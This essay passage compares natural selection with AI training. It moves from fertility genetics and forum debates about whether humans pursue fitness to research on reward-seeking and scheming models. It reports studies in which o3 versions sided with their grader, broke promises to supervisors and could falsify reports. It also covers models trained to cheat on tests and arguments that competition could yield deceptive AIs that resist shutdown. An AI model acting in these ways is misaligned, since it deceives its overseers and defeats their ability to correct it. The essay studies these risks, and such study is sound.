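The two averages differ because large families contain more of the children. If five women have one child each and five have three, the women average two children. But 15 of the 20 children grow up in families of three, so the average child's family has 2.5. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which *θ* is always one more than *f*. The change per generation is then *h*², which they set at 0.3.

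At that speed, a country with 1.5 children per woman would return to 2.1 in two generations, or about 60 years. South Korea would need four generations. By 2100, Europe's fertility rate would rise to 2.46, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations method on which the projection is based, and the world's population would reach 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

Fertility has not followed this forecast so far. Collins and Page expected the world's fertility rate to be 2.21 in the last years of this century, but it is already close to that. In an earlier paper, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery. But in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that where women's lifetime births have fallen to low levels, they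 have not rebounded.

The formula may still be right about genes. It predicts a rise of 0.3 children per generation if everything else stays the same, but other conditions have changed much faster. Mexico's fertility rate fell from about seven children per woman in 1970 to 1.6 in 2023. By the formula, selection would have added about half a child over that time, so other changes had at least ten times as large an effect.

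Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, make two further objections. Groups with large families are having smaller ones too. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women by region, religion, education and type of settlement. Children also don't always follow their parents. Suppose women of a high-fertility type have an average of *F* daughters each, and a fraction *p* of those daughters grow up to be the same type. If nobody joins from outside, the type grows only when

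*p* × *F* > 1.

In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, but only 80% of those daughters are also high-fertility, so each woman leaves 0.96 high-fertility daughters. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility type. The population settles at about three quarters high-fertility women but still shrinks by just over 1% a generation. As in the earlier example of two declining types, the type with more offspring can gain share while the total falls.

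*Composition Beats Collapse*, by Galiani and Sosa, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, fitted to American and world data, groups with many children keep enough of them as members for the population to grow again. The two models differ mainly in *p* and *F*, which are very hard to forecast because they depend more on future religion, schooling and work than on biology.

This kind of switching is mostly cultural, because people can leave their parents' religion but still carry the alleles they inherited. If conditions stayed stable for long enough, genetic selection for wanting more children should therefore have an effect. That may take centuries, and recently conditions have not stayed stable for even one generation.

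Selection could also act on other traits linked to family size, and these links vary from place to place. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study in which men with higher scores on military tests had more children, while a study from Iceland found a negative link. A trend in one country is therefore weak evidence about humanity as a whole.

### What "inclusive genetic fitness" means

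Writers on internet forums about AI often discuss whether people have departed from what evolution selected for, as an analogy for training AI. They usually say that evolution selected people for "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF. This term isn't standard in biology, and it can mean Hamilton's inclusive fitness, the growth in an allele's share of the gene pool, or the total number of copies of a person's genes.

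Suppose a woman has two children, and her help allows her brother to have two more than he otherwise would. Her inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense is 2 + ½ × 2 = 3. If she carries one copy of a rare allele, those four children will carry 1.5 copies of it on average, so the number of copies goes up. But whether the allele's share goes up depends on how many children other people have. It will rise if most people have one child and fall if most have four.

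Inclusive fitness is a property of an organism, whereas an increase in share happens to an allele. "People don't maximise IGF" could therefore mean that people leave fewer descendants than they could, that their alleles are becoming less common, or that they don't have fitness as a goal. Most of the forum writers are arguing about the third claim, but much of their evidence concerns the first two.

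### Have people departed from what evolution selected for?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people do not have fitness as a goal. He imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your genes. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once, but most people would be horrified. He also asks whether parents would stop loving a child whose mind had been moved to a computer and who no longer had a genome.

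People's answers to such strange questions may be unreliable, but their ordinary behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a debate between the forum writers TekhneMakre and Jacob Cannell, TekhneMakre points out that few men are very interested in donating sperm. Donation can produce many children and demands almost nothing of the donor, so a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be desperate to do it. Cannell replies that a few men do go to great lengths, even committing crimes, to father children this way. These cases show that humans can have such a goal, but that it is rare.

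In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) argues mainly from results, estimating that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. By that measure, he argues, it doesn't matter whether individuals think about their genes. Evolution would have failed if intelligent species tended to become too clever to reproduce and died out, but nobody has found the ruins of any such species.

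Readers objected that selection raises an allele's share, whatever happens to the total population, which is why the allele for working on a city's drains declined in the earlier example. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species. It does, but such selection is usually much weaker, and human numbers grew mainly because of farming, industry and medicine. That growth resulted from what people wanted and learned, but selection did not favour those desires for their eventual effect on population size.

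Sotala rejects the idea that evolution selected for fitness at all. In Sotala's example, a breeder who wants pale moths lets more of the pale ones breed, and the allele for paleness goes from 60% to 67.5% of copies in one generation. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the allele's higher fitness measures how strongly. In nature the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again when the air became cleaner. Sotala argues that selection likewise gave people particular desires, and that most people still have them. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children.

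One reader pointed out that a breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines which moths have more offspring. In nature the order is reversed, because birds ate the moths they could see most easily, and this determined which colour spread. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both changes of colour, while "selection for darkness" explains only one. Sotala didn't settle this point, but he accepted that a motive can persist after it stops having the effect that selection favoured it for. He still objects to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely unlike what selection favoured.

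*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and argues that people come close to wanting fitness itself, because most people want a future with many people like themselves, and propagating genes amounts to passing on one's traits. But if "like themselves" means human, other people's children satisfy the wish as well as one's own, and helping humanity in general doesn't raise the share of anyone's alleles. If it means resembling one's own family more than other families, the wish is much closer to fitness, but it is also less common, and many people who want it are content with one or two children.

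These writers agree more than their titles suggest, since none of them thinks that most people consciously try to maximise fitness. They mainly differ over what would count as success for evolution, and each standard gives a different result.

| Standard of success | Who uses it | How people have done |
|---|---|---|
| The number of humans | Cannell | Extremely well so far |
| People trying to spread their own genes | Soares and TekhneMakre | Badly, since few try |
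| People keeping the desires that selection favoured | Sotala | Fairly well, since most still have them |

No further facts about people could show which standard is correct, because evolution has no intentions to judge them against. TekhneMakre accepted this during the debate and stopped saying that humans were "misaligned" with evolution. He kept the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. The biology supports that claim, provided "select for" refers to the effects that made alleles spread.

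Some of the disagreement is about facts. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have produced fewer people, because curiosity and ambition led to the industrial economy that now supports billions. This is possible but can't be tested. The writers also disagree about the future. TekhneMakre expects people to depart further from fitness as they gain more power over their circumstances, and some people already hope to live without DNA. Cannell refuses to count predictions as evidence, but his own measure, the size of the human population, may soon start to fall. The United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

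## What does selection in training tell us about an AI's goals?

Writers on AI forums compare people's goals with what evolution selected for because they want to know what goals AI training will produce. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the network predicts human-written text well. They then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (typically a program or another model) scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they don't write goals into the weights.

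### The argument from evolution

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' fitness.
2. It produced humans, who mostly don't pursue fitness.
3. Developers select an AI's behaviour in a similar way, by a score.
4. A trained AI may therefore not pursue what its developers meant the score to capture.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues put the comparison in technical terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They asked when training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and warned that this objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness long after people took up farming,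 when technologies such as contraception arrived too fast for selection to respond. By analogy, an AI might behave as intended throughout training and stop doing so once it became much more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As the title suggests, their conclusion is far stronger than the "may" in line 4.

That line also covers two failures. The score may not measure what the developers want, as when a faulty test accepts broken code, or the model may come to pursue something other than a high score. Evolution can illustrate only the second failure, because nobody intended fitness to measure anything.

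### Objections and replies

Evolution changes genomes, and a genome only guides the growth of a brain, which then learns for years. Training changes the network that will later act. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution's failure to make people want fitness is very weak evidence about training. To face a comparable task, developers would have to give an AI a goal by choosing only the network's layout and learning settings, which nobody is trying to do.

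One reader replied that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution, because a low training error doesn't show how a network achieves it or, therefore, what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reply because direct access to the weights makes it easier to get a high score but doesn't help the training process select between two networks that score equally well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples from machine learning. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

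Sotala objects that the traits evolution favours keep changing, as with the pale and dark moths, whereas developers can reward the same thing throughout training. Sotala therefore expects AIs to be more likely than people to keep doing what they were selected for. A constant score probably does make training more reliable. But if the score is slightly wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time, so the model has many chances to learn the error.

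Developers can also choose the training examples, test the finished model and retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas nobody supervised evolution in this way. But if developers keep discarding models that look bad in tests, they are selecting again, and the models that remain may be good or may do well only in tests.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that analogies lose their value once direct evidence is available. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which helps in guessing about a future war, but it would be absurd to use this fact alone to estimate the casualties of a war already under way. Similarly, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now study trained models.

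I agree that experiments should now carry most of the weight.

The essay and the argument's defenders agree on the narrow claim TekhneMakre kept, which is that selection by a criterion need not produce agents that want to meet it. The human example doesn't show how often this happens, or what the agents will want instead.

### Several motives can earn the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat a model's behaviour as the work of many patterns of computation. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it, much as an allele spreads through its effects on bodies. Some patterns act like motives, favouring whatever actions seem likely to bring about a particular result. Describing them as motives is a way to predict what the model does, and does not imply that it has feelings.

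Their example is a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs. Its score is the number of tests its code passes plus a mark from another model. Suppose there are 100 tests, five of which are faulty and accept only wrong answers. An agent whose only goal is working code passes 95. An agent can pass all 100 by adding special cases for the faulty tests. It might do this for very different reasons.

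| Kind of agent | What it wants | Why it passes all 100 tests | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A high score | Passing raises the score | Keep doing whatever seems to earn reward |
| Schemer | Something that requires long-term power | A high score helps it get released | Try to gain power |
| Kludge | Many narrow things, such as passing each kind of test | Together they add up to a high score | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

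The three agents submit the same code, so they get the same score. The agent the developers hoped for, which wants working code, scores lower. The developers could help that agent by correcting the tests, or by telling the model during training that special cases are allowed, so that following instructions also earns full marks.

Mallen and Shlegeris also use considerations other than the score to guess which motive will develop. A single general goal may be simpler for a network to represent than hundreds of narrow ones. Almost any of the many possible long-term goals could produce a schemer. But a schemer has to work out each time that a high score serves its goal, and training may remove reasoning that never changes the result. These considerations conflict, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. Training also stops well short of the highest possible score. Many current models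 probably never cheat in certain ways simply because they never tried them in training, so training had no chance to reinforce them.

Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants influence over the released model's behaviour as an end in itself, or wants a close cause of that influence. Reward is the most familiar such cause. In January 2026, Mallen described other kinds of fitness-seeker in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. One kind cares only about the reward that follows its current action. Another, the influence-seeker, wants developers to release it and will give up reward to make that happen.

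Developers might tell these kinds apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the model control of its own reward inside a sealed system. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even if it meant never being released, while an influence-seeker would decline. Redwood Research warns that developers who train models to pass such tests may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

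A kludge resembles an adaptation-executer, an organism that carries out the responses selection gave it. Animals had little chance to become fitness-seekers, because they couldn't foresee how many descendants they would have. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about how developers train AI, and the program that grades them is sometimes stored on the computer they are working on. Evolution is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI will pursue the criterion it was selected by.

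### How traits spread in training

The Price equation applies to reinforcement learning as well as to organisms. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population. Let *s* measure some trait of an answer, and let *ω* be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait of a given answer doesn't change, then

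change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *ω* takes the place of relative fitness. The trait becomes more common if answers with it tend to gain probability, whether or not the grader checks for it.

Suppose a model that can't do arithmetic faces questions with four options, and each question comes with a user's hint that is right 75% of the time. The model follows the hint in 40 of 100 answers and gets 30 of those right. In the other 60 it can be right only when the hint is wrong, and then it has to guess among three options, so it gets about 5 right. If a training step makes right answers 13% more likely and wrong ones 7% less likely, the share of answers that follow the hint becomes

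0.30 × 1.13 + 0.10 × 0.93 = 0.432.

Hint-following has risen from 40% to 43.2%, although the grader checked only whether answers were right. If the hints were right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, hint-following would stay at 40%.

Soubki and colleagues trained copies of a small language model with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the Price equation closely predicted the change. Following hints had earned these models reward, so it resembles a proxy motive, like a taste for sugar. A model better at arithmetic would have gained less from the hints, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

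The equation gives the change over only one step. To predict how a behaviour will change over a whole training run, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics and multiplies how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning by its advantage under the scoring rule. A behaviour that never occurs can't spread, just as selection can't favour an allele that no organism carries. A related formula links the rise in reward to the spread of scores among answers to the same question, much as Fisher linked the rise in fitness to its variance. After the developers fitted one constant on a single run, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

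Other researchers have asked when training should favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 chances for reinforcement, and so does a habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks instead, each task's own trick gets only 10 chances, while the general habit still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model of this reasoning to show that reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward at first and carries over between tasks better than narrow skills do.

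In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for models that learn narrow tricks.

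### Do models side with their grader?

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell these goals apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model different beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Quotation style doesn't affect how the code runs, so if each copy adopts the style it believes the grader rewards, it is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

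They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, but it did worse with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The team then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend towards siding with the grader was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

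Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using the tool. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the opposite. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
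|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

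Models trained to cheat on coding tests also shifted more towards the grader's preferred style. After this training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but does not always do so.

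Humans ended up with proxy motives, whereas the o3 versions moved closer to pursuing the score itself. That is still a problem for developers if the score rewards finishing a task dishonestly.

### Training that carries over

Some training does spread good behaviour to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report experiments on older versions of the company's model, Claude. Training some models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut those models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped.

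When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results in separate audits did not. This supports Mallen and Shlegeris's point that similar scores can come from different motives. It also shows that developers can influence what a model learns by choosing its training material, which evolution could not do.

OpenAI reports similar evidence from reinforcement learning. Its researchers rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on over 80% of more than 50 tests of good behaviour. The tests went well beyond the training conversations, so the model had learned more than a set of approved answers. But a reward-seeker could also do well on a test it recognised, so we can't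 tell from high scores alone why a model behaves well.

### Would competition favour selfish AIs?

A separate argument concerns selection among AI systems rather than within the training of one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, new versions inherit much from old ones, and the more successful ones displace their rivals. He expects competing companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to whichever AIs are most effective, and he expects those AIs to be deceptive and to seek power.

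*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a reply paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who accept that AIs meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet most are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. On their account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. People likewise decide which AIs to develop and release, and they want safe, cooperative ones.

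Boudry adds that fierce competition between companies need not make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Even hostile governments don't want weapons that attack their makers.

The distinction between breeding and wild selection is sound, and it defeats the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone lead to selfishness. But breeders select on what they can measure, and this can mislead them. For example, a hen may lay well because she harms her cage-mates. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. Customers also can't easily see why an AI behaves well, whereas passengers can see that a plane has crashed. The o3 versions that broke their promises were under human control throughout.

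Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AIs might well evolve a desire for dominance and resist being switched off if people ever let them compete freely, with the most ruthless surviving and copying themselves. He sees no sign that this will happen soon. The danger would begin if AIs could copy themselves onto unsupervised computers, because copies that were better at avoiding deletion would then become more common, whatever their developers had wanted.
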